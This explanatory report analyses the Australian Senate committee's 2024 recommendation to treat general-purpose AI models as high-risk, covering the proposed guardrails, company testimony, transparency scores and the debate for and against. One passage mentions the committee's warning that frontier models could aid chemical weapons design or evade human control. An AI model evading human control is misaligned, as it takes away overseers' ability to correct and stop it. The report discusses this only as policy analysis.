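# The Australian Senate Committee's Recommendation to List General-Purpose AI Models as High-Risk

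## What the committee recommended and what "high-risk" would have meant

In November 2024 a committee of the Australian Senate recommended that a new AI law treat general-purpose AI models as high-risk. People can use a general-purpose model for many purposes, including ones its developer did not intend. The committee's main example was the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to recognise and generate language, and which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Recommendation 3 of the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the committee asked the government to draw up a list of high-risk uses for the law that "explicitly includes" general-purpose models. Companies that build these models would then have had legal duties of testing, transparency and accountability.

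The government never wrote the list, and in December 2025 it dropped its plan for those duties. In a response dated March 2026, the Australian Government (2026) answered Recommendation 3 together with eleven others. It neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The mandatory AI rules it announced later in 2026 follow a different design.

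### The committee and its standing

A select committee is a temporary committee that the Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, sets up to look into one subject. It collects written submissions, questions witnesses and reports back. It cannot make law, and its recommendations do not bind the government.

The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its terms of reference, set out in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* (2024), included bias, threats to democracy, AI's environmental impact, and its benefits in health and climate management. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September.

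Six senators sat on the committee, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Members* page. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin, who replaced Fatima Payman in July 2024, held the second Labor seat. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds came from the Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, and David Pocock sat as an independent. Labor held only two of the six seats, so the report did not simply represent the government's view. The two Coalition senators dissented.

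The committee was due to report by 19 September 2024, but on 17 September the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could consider any effect of generative AI on the United States election. Early in September the government had published a detailed plan for regulating AI, with comments open until 4 October (research centre ADM+S, *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*, 2024). The extension also let the committee frame its first three recommendations as answers to that plan, which is needed to understand them.

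### What the government had proposed

The plan was *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a Department of Industry, Science and Resources paper usually called the proposals paper. It proposed ten legal duties, the "mandatory guardrails", for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Developers build or train a model or system, and deployers use it in a product, service or workplace.

"High-risk" was therefore the threshold at which the guardrails would apply. A company could still sell a high-risk system if it met the guardrails, and the department asked separately whether Australia should prohibit some uses outright. Below the threshold the guardrails would not apply, and the department wanted uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather to continue unimpeded.

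For most AI, the label would depend on the use. An organisation would take the known or foreseeable uses of its system and ask whether they risked harming:

- an individual's rights under Australian or international human rights law
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
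- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk under this test, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. Facial recognition could be high-risk in some uses but not necessarily in others, such as unlocking one's own phone.

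Once a system crossed the threshold, the department proposed to divide the ten guardrails between developer and deployer roughly as follows.

| Guardrail | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, roles and a compliance strategy | Publish the same, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of the particular use |
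| 3. Data governance | Check and record the quality and origin of training data, and keep it secure | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Test the model, then monitor and refine the system after release | Watch for new risks in operation |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing users | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI informs a decision about them |
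| 7. Challenge | None | Give affected people a way to complain |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain the model's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keep technical documentation | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Demonstrate compliance before deployment | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or major changes |

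Developers of general-purpose models would have faced heavier versions of some of these duties. They would have had to run adversarial tests to draw out dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and to address risks across all the customer uses they could foresee, whereas a deployer would have answered only for its own use. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. The burden in practice would have depended partly on whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator carried out the conformity assessment, which the department left open.

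The department also set out three legal routes for imposing the guardrails. Under Option 1, agencies would write them into existing laws, sector by sector. Under Option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law containing the definitions and the guardrails. These would take effect only as other laws were amended to refer to them, and existing regulators would enforce them. Option 3 was a new AI Act covering the whole economy, with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers, and the Act could exempt fields, such as medical devices, where the law already gave similar protection.

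The choice of option mattered especially to developers of general-purpose models, because many Australian laws place obligations on businesses that use AI and not on those that build it. The department warned that Option 2 might not cover developers for that reason, and that Option 1 could introduce duties before release only in sectors whose laws already allowed them. Option 3 would include new powers over developers.

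### What it had already proposed for general-purpose models

The department put general-purpose models in a high-risk category of their own rather than judging them by how they are used. It reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. Its definition, adapted from a Canadian bill, covered any model "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" for a range of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems.

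The paper is inconsistent about whether the department meant all such models or only the most powerful. The department first writes that the category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Eleven pages later, it proposes applying the guardrails to all GPAI models. It then asks readers whether that is right and how the guardrails might differ between "low-risk and high-risk GPAI models", which implies that some are low-risk.

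Law firms explaining the paper to clients emphasized different parts of it. Thomsons' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* reported a proposal to cover every general-purpose model. MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* focused on the request for feedback about whether to cover all of them or a subset. Both accounts matched the text, which proposed full coverage but left open whether to narrow it.

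The proposal set no compute threshold, meaning a cut-off based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The department asked whether one would be suitable, and offered 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS" as examples. (Its glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but figures of that size make sense only as the total for a whole training run.) On its face, the Australian proposal was closer to Canada's bill, which would have put guardrails on every general-purpose model, than to the European Union's AI Act, which sets minimum duties for all of them and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk".

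The definition was loose, which mattered if the guardrails were to apply to everything it covered. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* observed that the proposal paper separates general-purpose models, which people can adapt to new purposes, from narrow AI, which they must redesign, but does not explain where adapting ends and redesigning begins. Its example was a simple statistical model that sorts flowers. Someone could rework it to sort trees, and it might then count as general-purpose. A regulator would be unlikely to pursue that case, but a law that imposed ten duties based on the term would have needed a tighter definition.

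### How the three recommendations fit together

The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the committee's report, addresses the department's questions. The committee rejected Option 1 because it thought the result would likely be siloed and inconsistent rules. It saw merit in both other options and, in Recommendation 1, chose Option 3, a dedicated AI law for the whole economy. It accepted that such a law might duplicate existing ones and asked the government to keep the overlap small.

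In Recommendation 2, the committee asked for the law to define high-risk uses through principles and a "non-exhaustive list" of named uses. A use missing from the list could still be high-risk under the principles. The committee reasoned that a list alone could miss dangerous uses as the technology changed, while principles alone would leave businesses unsure whether their uses counted as high-risk. It noted that submitters as different as the Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia supported the combination.

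Recommendation 3 would then have put general-purpose models on the list. The committee said it wanted a response that "explicitly defines general purpose AI models as high-risk", which suggests that a developer could not have used the principles to argue that its own model posed little risk. The committee did not say whether a harmless model could be exempted. The department had raised that possibility for listed uses, citing the European Union's mechanism for exempting low-risk ones.

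Recommendation 3 would have had much less force without the AI Act proposed in Recommendation 1. Listing a model as high-risk mainly puts duties on its developer, and according to the department's own analysis, the Act was the option that would reliably reach developers.

Recommendation 3 added less to the proposals paper than its wording suggests. The department had already proposed guardrails for all general-purpose models and drafted the duties. The committee turned this tentative proposal into a firm request and asked for the models to be named on the list. It also passed over narrower options. Its report separately defines "frontier" models as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security, but Recommendation 3 is not limited to them and sets no threshold of computing power or capability. The committee's reasons focus on large multinationals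 such as Amazon, Meta and Google, but the recommendation would also cover a small firm's model.

### A model on a list of uses

The committee's report defined general-purpose AI as systems with "a wide range of possible uses, both intended and unintended by the developers". It added that they often need little modification for new tasks, and that other developers build more specialised products on them. One language system might support chatbots, advertisement writing, decision assistants and translation.

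The committee named AlphaStar, Chinchilla, Codex, DALL-E 2, Gopher and "ChatGPT-4" as examples. This is an odd set because AlphaStar plays only one video game, StarCraft II, while Chinchilla and Gopher are language models, Codex writes code and DALL-E 2 makes images. The committee credited the passage to a Future of Life Institute paper from May 2022, but ChatGPT did not exist until months later, so at least one example must have come from elsewhere.

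The definition also refers to "systems", while Recommendation 3 refers to "models". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had distinguished the two. The ChatGPT app, for example, is a system, and GPT-4 is the model inside it. A more awkward mismatch is that the list covers high-risk *uses*, such as screening job applicants or assessing someone for a loan, whereas a model is a thing that people might use for either or neither. The department had avoided this problem by keeping general-purpose models in a separate category from uses, but the committee included them in the list.

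A lawmaker could have read Recommendation 3 in two ways. On the first reading, building and supplying a general-purpose model would itself be regulated, and the developer would have duties regardless of how customers used the model. On the second, every use of such a model would be high-risk, so a business using a chatbot to tidy up an internal memo would be a deployer of high-risk AI and would have to meet the guardrails that apply to deployers. The committee wrote of holding "these developers" to higher requirements, which favours the first reading, but the recommendation itself does not mention developers, so whoever drafted the Act would have had to choose.

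## The case for listing general-purpose models

The four majority senators argue for Recommendation 3 in the Parliament of Australia chapter on regulating the industry. They begin with faults that any generative AI might have, but most of their reasons for singling out general-purpose models concern the conduct of a few large companies.

### The majority's reasons

A generative model can absorb bias from training data in which some social groups appear too often or too rarely. If organisations then rely on the model for decisions, they repeat that bias on a large scale. It can also produce false statements because it predicts likely text rather than looking up facts. The committee was especially worried about such errors in health care and legal services. It stressed transparency because people need to know what data went into a model and how it produces its outputs in order to find and correct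 bias. It accepted that even with transparency, nobody might be able to explain fully why a generative model gave a particular answer, which could make such models unsuitable for some high-risk settings.

All of that supports regulating AI in general. For treating general-purpose models as a special case, the committee gave seven reasons:

- the lack of transparency around the models
- the market power of the companies that build them
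- those companies' record of avoiding accountability and regulation
- what the committee called the "theft" of Australian copyrighted work
- the scraping of personal and private information without consent
- the breadth and scale of the models' possible uses
- the companies' avoidance of the committee's own questions

Breadth of use is the only one of the committee's reasons that concerns what the models can do. The committee did not develop the point, but it is a serious one. If thousands of products run on one model, a flaw in the model can affect all of them, and no single customer is well placed to find or fix it. The department's worry about unforeseeable risks is part of the same argument. Respondents to its 2023 consultation had raised that worry, particularly for frontier models.

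The committee did not name catastrophic misuse, its gravest concern about capabilities, among its reasons for Recommendation 3, unless "breadth and scale" was meant to cover it. Earlier in the chapter, it had warned that people might use frontier models to design chemical weapons, attack safety-critical software or spread persuasive disinformation, and that such models might evade human control. It had also called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation. Catastrophic misuse would have fitted the term "high-risk" better than most of the reasons the committee gave. It would also have supported a narrower recommendation, since it concerns the most capable models and not every general-purpose one.

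### What the companies told senators

When senators asked Amazon, Google and Meta how they collected training data, all three testified that they used publicly available information and that website owners could keep their crawlers out with a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid. The senators were more interested in the data they hold about users of their other services, which the committee thought gave the companies an advantage in building LLMs.

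Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number" of recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, to improve the service. It responded to a longer list of questions about Alexa by citing its terms of use and privacy policy, which left most of them unanswered. Senators also asked whether Amazon trained its models on the films, books and recordings it distributes through Prime Video, Kindle and Audible. The Australian Society of Authors reported that Matt Levey, Amazon's regional head of public policy, told the August hearing that he was not familiar with the answer. Amazon later replied in writing that it does not disclose specific sources of training data.

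Google said clearly that it does not train models on customers' data from Google Cloud and Workspace unless they agree. Senators then asked about Gmail and Google Books, and later sent a list of 28 Google products and services, asking which had supplied user data for training. Both times, Google said that it trained its models on publicly available information.

Meta's evidence caused the most controversy. A senator asked Melinda Claybaugh, its global privacy director, whether the company had trained AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. Claybaugh first denied it, then confirmed it under pressure, as reported in Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024). The admission covered public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not answer written questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. It said it did not use data from the accounts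 of under-18s, but did not say whether it used photographs of children posted by their parents, or posts that adults had made as children.

The Senate committee's full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), gives the companies' answers on copyright in a later chapter. Google's Lucinda Longcroft acknowledged that the company trains on copyrighted works without permission or payment. Longcroft argued that because copyright lasts for decades, a model trained without protected works would contain little information about modern events and social issues. Meta said it had too much data to know which public material was under copyright. Amazon repeated that it does not disclose its sources and said it respects artists' rights.

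"Avoidance" fairly describes much of this record, though not Google's answer on copyright. "Theft" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Australian Copyright Council told the inquiry that training on protected works without a licence "may constitute an infringement", and that existing exceptions were unlikely to apply. The Attorney-General's Department called the issues "complex, global, and contested". McGrath and Reynolds shared the majority's concern about the practice, objecting in their *Dissenting report* that developers often take data from the internet with no safeguard for its owners.

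### The Transparency Index

The committee also cited evidence from outside its hearings, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the edition the committee used, scored 14 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These covered the resources that went into each company's main model, the model itself and its use after release. The developers supplied reports, two researchers independently scored each answer, and the developers could contest the results.

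The average score was 58 out of 100, up from 37 in October 2023, though the committee did not mention the increase. It quoted the below-average scores of OpenAI, Google and Amazon and noted that developers were most secretive about data. It also named Meta among the developers with a "glaring absence of transparency", although Meta had scored 60, slightly above average.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), gives the committee's argument more support. It scored 13 companies, and the average was about 41. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. The table shows the results for OpenAI and the three companies that the committee criticised by name.

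| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | How it obtained training data (2025) | What the data contain (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of indicators on a topic that the company satisfied. The two years' totals are not strictly comparable, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some of the decline is real. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

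The 2025 results also cover testing, which the guardrails would have required. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release. None of the three companies that the committee criticised by name was among them.

Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will make companies more open about several of these topics. Copyright lawsuits, for example, give developers a reason to withhold information about their data. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. But the index measures how much a company discloses, so a company that disclosed everything about a dangerous model would score well.

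### Whether bad conduct makes a model high-risk

The government's proposed test for high-risk AI was based on the harm a use might do to people, groups or society. A company's size, its record with regulators and its conduct before a Senate committee are not direct evidence of that harm.

The chance that a model causes harm depends partly on how carefully its developer tests it, and outsiders cannot judge that if the developer tells them little. Companies that would not answer a Senate committee are also unlikely to tell their customers much unless the law makes them. Both points support legal duties to test and disclose, but they are weaker reasons for giving every general-purpose model the same label, because conduct varies so much between companies. Recommendation 3 would have treated IBM, xAI and Midjourney alike, although IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index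 and the other two scored 14.

For several of the committee's complaints, other laws offer a more direct remedy.

The limits of listing are clearest for copyright. The guardrail on data governance would have made developers record where their training data came from, which might have helped an author prove that a company had used a book. It would not have made the company ask permission or pay. The committee evidently saw this, because it dealt with copyright separately. In Recommendation 9 it asked the government to make AI developers disclose, license and pay for the copyrighted works in their training data. These duties would apply whether or not a model was high-risk.

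A high-risk label would also not have given Australians a general right to opt out of AI training, though an amendment to privacy law could. Meta told senators that Australians had no such right because Australian law, unlike European law, did not require one, as Brookes reported in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*. On the day Meta gave evidence, politicians and academics called for stronger legal protection of personal information, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*.

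Market power is even less relevant to the guardrails, none of which would limit it. *'Who, moi?' Australian Google exec denies the tech giant dominates search* (Startup Daily, 2024) describes Google's denial to the committee that it dominated internet search, which came weeks after an American judge had found that it ran an illegal search monopoly. Senators could reasonably doubt the company's candour after that, but the exchange is little evidence of whether its language models might injure anyone.

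Breadth of use and lack of transparency are the best remaining reasons for a risk label, and they are stronger together. A business that builds on a general-purpose model cannot assess it properly without information from the developer, and only the developer can change the model for every customer at once. It therefore makes sense to place some duties on developers, regardless of one's opinion of Amazon or Meta.

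### An example: summarising meetings

If a ten-person accounting firm paid a foreign developer for access to an LLM and used it to summarise staff meetings, the way Parliament wrote the law would determine who had to comply with the guardrails.

| What the law treats as high-risk | Foreign developer | Accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Only particular uses | Probably nothing for this use | Probably nothing |
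| The model, with duties on developers only | All the developer's duties | Nothing |
| The model, and therefore every use of it | All the developer's duties | All the deployer's duties |

If the law covered only uses, the firm would consider whether its summaries could seriously harm anyone. Summaries of routine meetings probably couldn't. That could change if managers began using them to assess staff, since the committee also wanted "high-risk" to include AI that affects people's rights at work. The developer might separately owe duties because another customer used the same model to screen job applicants.

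If the law listed the model, the developer would have to test it, record the origin of its training data and demonstrate compliance before the accounting firm used it. The developer would also have to explain the model's limits, so the firm might learn, for instance, that the model sometimes credits a remark to the wrong person. Listing would therefore give a firm of ten people information that it could not have produced itself.

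On the broadest reading, though, the firm itself would have to publish a policy saying who oversees the tool, train that person, keep records, report incidents to the developer and give affected people a way to complain. That is a lot to require of a firm that uses the tool to write staff meeting minutes. The committee probably did not intend this, but it did not exempt deployers.

The committee also did not say which duties would apply to a company that builds another developer's model into its own product. The accounting firm would more likely buy a meeting app from a software company that had built the foreign model into it. That software company would be both deploying a model and developing a system. Nor did the committee explain how Australia would enforce duties against an overseas developer. The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, had told the inquiry that most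 of the industry was based abroad, and had recommended an audit body to hold companies to their claims about their products.

### Other supporters

In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) supported all of the chair's recommendations and urged the government to move faster by giving priority to mandatory guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. Parliament was entering its last sitting week of the year, possibly the last before an election. Pocock thought the evidence from Google, Meta and Amazon showed the danger of leaving technology companies to regulate themselves, and that transparency about the sources of LLM training data was urgent. Like the committee, however, Pocock dealt with copyright separately and asked for a bill to amend the Copyright Act. The Greens also attached additional comments to the report and did not dissent.

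Sheldon, the chair, had been just as critical during the hearings. When Amazon could not say whether it had trained models on Australian work from Audible, Kindle and Prime Video, Sheldon said this "defies belief". The Australian Society of Authors welcomed the questioning and complained that Amazon and Google had argued for access to copyrighted works without mentioning that they could license them.

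Unions and creative groups mostly asked for measures more specific than a risk label. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union, wanted developers to publish summaries of their training data so that its members could find out whether a model had been trained on their work. It also wanted consent and compensation. Guilds representing screenwriters, editors, designers and cinematographers asked for an opt-in system, with continuing payments when AI companies make money from outputs based on their members' work. A duty to disclose training data would help both the union and the guilds, but neither group's demands depend on classing a model as high-risk.

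AI safety groups made an argument about capabilities that the committee left out of its reasons. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy organisation, pointed to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which Australia and other governments recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It said that Australia had thereby committed to developing ways to evaluate such models. It also cited a University of Queensland survey in which compulsory audits before release were the public's second most popular priority for AI. The guardrails would have required something similar. Good Ancestors' chief executive, Greg Sadler, asked for an Australian AI safety institute to study the risks of the next generation of frontier models. Pocock took up the idea and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget.

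## The case against listing them

### The Coalition dissent

The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, answered Recommendation 3 in one sentence, writing that the law would not need a list if it defined high-risk AI through sufficiently robust principles. They had given their reason under Recommendation 2, where they wrote that such principles "would already capture" any use that belonged on the list.

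This objection is mostly to lists rather than to the models. By the senators' reasoning, an LLM that deserved the label would get it under the principles anyway. They clearly did not think LLMs were safe. They warned that models might reveal private information in later outputs, and that foreign actors could use AI trained on Australians' personal data to target particular people. They described the companies' possible breaches of copyright law as only the beginning of the threat to intellectual property. They also called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace. That was unfair, since the government had published its plan for mandatory guardrails that September, which the dissent itself discusses.

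In the Parliament of Australia chapter on regulation, the majority replied that principles alone "may create uncertainty". That uncertainty is greater for general-purpose models than for most AI, because the department's principles depend on foreseeable uses and the developer of an LLM cannot foresee most of the model's uses. To settle whether these models are high-risk, the principles would have to mention models with a very wide range of uses, which would amount to listing them.

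Swinburne University of Technology (2024) gave the dissenting senators some independent support. It argued that principles adapt better than a list to new models and cover the harms of general-purpose AI more adequately. But it also thought the department's draft read more like a set of issues to consider than a set of principles. The senators were willing to do without a list if the principles were robust, and Swinburne doubted that the draft ones were.

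The senators also objected to the AI Act on which Recommendation 3 depended. They wanted an Act only as a last resort, for gaps that Parliament could not fill by amending existing laws, though they did not "necessarily oppose" one. They expected it to reduce private-sector productivity when productivity was barely growing. They cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), all of which pointed to existing regulation. DIGI is a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, two of the companies the dissent criticised.

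Some regulators also objected to the Act. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (2024) brings together Australia's competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators. *Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law* (Cropp and Panichi, 2024) reports that the forum saw no need for AI-specific laws and thought they would infringe on the boundaries between its members. Regulators have an interest in keeping their existing responsibilities, but they would also have had to work alongside whoever enforced the new Act.

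The committee answered with the department's list of gaps in existing law. Many statutes assume that a human acts or decides, which leaves the legal responsibility of AI developers and deployers unclear. A person harmed by an AI system may also be unable to use the law without knowing how the system was built and run. The dissenters could have accepted all of this, because their condition for an Act was a gap that amendments could not fill. But they wanted the government to try amendments first, while the majority feared that fixing one area of law at a time would let some rights "fall through the cracks" in the meantime.

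### Whether the risk lies in the use

Technology companies and their industry bodies mostly argued that the risk of a general-purpose model depends on how people use it. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) rejected a default high-risk label for this reason. It gave customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as examples of low-risk AI that the label would cover.

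Other submissions took much the same position. SOMO, a Dutch research group openly critical of technology companies, examines their lobbying in *Australia*. It reports that DIGI strongly recommended against classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk. DIGI told SOMO that it was not trying to shield high-risk uses from regulation, but was concerned about a definition broad enough to capture customer service chatbots. SOMO found a similar approach in the submissions of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google.

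The companies objected to a broad law as well as to the high-risk label. Amazon, the software company Atlassian and National Australia Bank were among dozens of businesses that wanted rules aimed at specific high-risk uses, possibly including facial recognition (McGuire, *Australian AI Act*, 2024). Google opposed a standalone law and warned of the regulatory burden on an "already-stretched economy" (Sinha, *Google warns of regulatory burden, rejects standalone AI law in Australia*, 2025). In June 2025, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, was still asking for a "clear and narrow definition" of high-risk uses (BSA, *Australia*, 2025).

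The Tech Council of Australia (TCA) took a slightly different position, because it backed the combination of principles and a list that became Recommendation 2. This does not count as support for Recommendation 3, since a company can want a list for certainty without wanting its own product on it. In a briefing to members on the proposals paper, TCA preferred to leave enforcement with established regulators and treated the thresholds as an open question.

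The Australian Information Industry Association also wanted a list, but a short one, with regular reviews and a way for developers to dispute an entry. It proposed that AI should count as high-risk only when it poses a "clear and imminent threat of harm". That test would exclude nearly every general-purpose model at release, because harm becomes imminent when somebody uses the model for something dangerous. By then it is too late for the developer to test the model first.

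ASIC (2024), the corporate regulator, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about the models. It supported guardrails for all of them because nobody can foresee how people might use them and because they could cause harm. The consumer group CHOICE also wanted all general-purpose systems designated high-risk. So did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an independent research organisation quoted by SOMO. It listed help with weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse material among the models' potentially catastrophic risks.

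The chatbot example is a strong argument against making every use of a general-purpose model high-risk. The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* made a similar complaint as a deployer, since a default label would cover the university's own low-risk chatbots. The example is a much weaker argument against duties that fall only on developers, whose models also serve riskier customers. Exempting deployers with low-risk uses would meet the objection, as it would for the accounting firm that summarises its meetings.

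Science & Technology Australia, which represents more than 225,000 scientists and technologists, supported regulation but shared the industry's concern. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), it backed an AI Act and a list, but wanted the full guardrails only for high-risk applications of general-purpose models.

An AI safety group raised what may be the most damaging objection. *Mandatory Guardrails*, its summary of its own submission, argues that a single set of duties for all models, developers and deployers would probably cause overregulation, underregulation or both. It does not assume that the models are harmless. Duties written with chemical weapons in mind would be absurd for a small model that drafts product descriptions, while duties that a small developer could manage would require too little of a company training one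 of the most capable models in the world. Recommendation 3 offered no way to distinguish between these two kinds of model.

### Who can afford to comply

Some developers had told the department that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that "the firms with the resources to develop these models" could afford, at the very least, to comply.

This reply is convincing for Amazon, Google and Meta. In *Increased AI regulation?*, the lawyers Burrett, Gordon and colleagues (2024) also expected the listing to directly affect major technology companies. But the recommendation covers general-purpose models whoever builds them, and the reply is less convincing for other developers.

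A small language model can cost a tiny fraction as much to train as a frontier model, yet its developer would face the same adversarial testing and conformity assessment. Many organisations adapt models that others have trained, and they might owe a developer's duties too, because the proposals paper defined developers to include those who "adapt, or combine" AI models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and modify them. It told a New South Wales inquiry that a laboratory connected with Yale and the Swiss university EPFL had used Llama 2 to build Meditron, a medical model. A university laboratory can therefore produce a capable model without anything like Meta's budget, so the committee cannot infer that an organisation with the means to develop a model also has the means to comply.

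Meditron is a weak case for an exemption, though, because a medical model could injure patients and would probably be high-risk under the ordinary principles however little money its builders had. BSA offered a better example in a 2025 statement about European rules, arguing that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not have the same legal duties as the developer of a large model with broad public uses.

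Small firms would also have trouble meeting some guardrails, whatever their budgets. Someone who adapts Llama can record the data they add, but only Meta knows where the rest came from. Meta, in turn, cannot monitor or correct every copy of a model that people run on their own computers. In a submission to the Productivity Commission, Meta said that developers valued open models for their transparency, customisability and security. Customisation is useful to small firms, but it also makes it harder for the original developer to stay responsible for the result.

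Industry bodies suggested ways to reduce the burden. Ai Group (2024), which represents employers from multinationals to family businesses, found the inclusion of general-purpose models understandable but wanted clearer indicators, and worried that the rules would burden small and medium-sized firms too heavily. FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk Settings Proposals Paper Submission* asked for clear definitions of each company's role in the supply chain. The Australian Information Industry Association suggested that small firms start with lighter duties and take on more as they grow, and proposed "sandboxes" where they could test products before complying in full. All of these proposals could be combined with Recommendation 3, and they are arguments for drafting the duties carefully.

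A large company that can afford to comply may still decide that Australia is not worth the trouble, or release a product there later. The association warned that a complicated framework could deter companies from entering the market, but it did not estimate how many. It also said that there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no body to enforce them, so compulsory outside assessment could delay products because of a lack of qualified assessors. The department had left open who would do the assessments, and allowing internal ones at first would have avoided most of that delay.

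The association also objected to disclosing training data, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the data do not show whether a model will perform well in a particular job. It recommended testing the model's outputs instead. That is sensible advice for a business choosing a tool, but it would not help a novelist find out whether a developer copied a book, and the committee wanted transparency for that purpose too.

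The large figures in this debate estimate what AI might be worth to Australia, rather than the cost of compliance. DIGI cited research estimating that widespread business adoption of AI could add $170 billion to $600 billion a year to Australia's GDP by 2030. The dissenting senators cited a forecast of 200,000 new jobs and up to $115 billion a year. Microsoft's submission used the same two numbers, drawing on Tech Council studies. SOMO reports that Microsoft had paid for that research and for the research DIGI cited. Even if the forecasts are right, a reader would still need to know how much of that value the guardrails would remove and how much harm they would prevent.

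### The Productivity Commission's case

The Productivity Commission is the government's independent economic advisory body. Its central argument in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a submission on the proposals paper, is that regulators should weigh the harm a rule would prevent against all of the rule's downsides, including lost innovation.

It also asks them to compare AI with what would happen without it. A self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver, because people also die on the roads without self-driving cars. A diagnostic tool that makes some mistakes may still be an improvement in a remote town that cannot find enough health workers. The commission argued that a test based only on the harm AI might do would label many uses high-risk even where they made people safer.

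The commission recommended waiting to see how general-purpose models develop, then dealing with real risks as they emerge. It thought rules written for hypothetical harms would probably miss the harms that mattered or cost more than they saved. It also thought that Australia, which imports most of its AI, should usually follow international rules. Special Australian requirements for general-purpose models would probably damage the economy in the long run unless the country had a unique need for them.

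The commission therefore argued that the government should first check whether existing law covers a risk, then try to clarify or amend that law, and only then consider new regulation, preferably without singling out a technology. It concluded that this approach ruled out an economy-wide AI Act. The government could give agencies more resources where they lacked the staff or expertise to enforce existing law.

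The commission's reasoning about lists was better than the Coalition's. An incomplete or outdated list gives businesses "false certainty", because a company may assume its product is allowed if it isn't listed. A non-exhaustive list reduces that danger but does not remove it. The commission would accept examples of high-risk and low-risk uses as guidance if regulators kept them current, so it was closer to the committee on this than its opposition to an AI Act might suggest.

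Waiting is reasonable when a harm can be undone or compensated, as the commission pointed out some AI harms can be, but it is a poor policy for the harms that worried the AI safety groups. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon, evidence that the risk was real would come too late to be much use. The comparison with a world without AI is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which might replace a doctor's second opinion in one place and a search engine in another. The commission's method works best once somebody has chosen a use, but a developer's pre-release duties have to apply before then.

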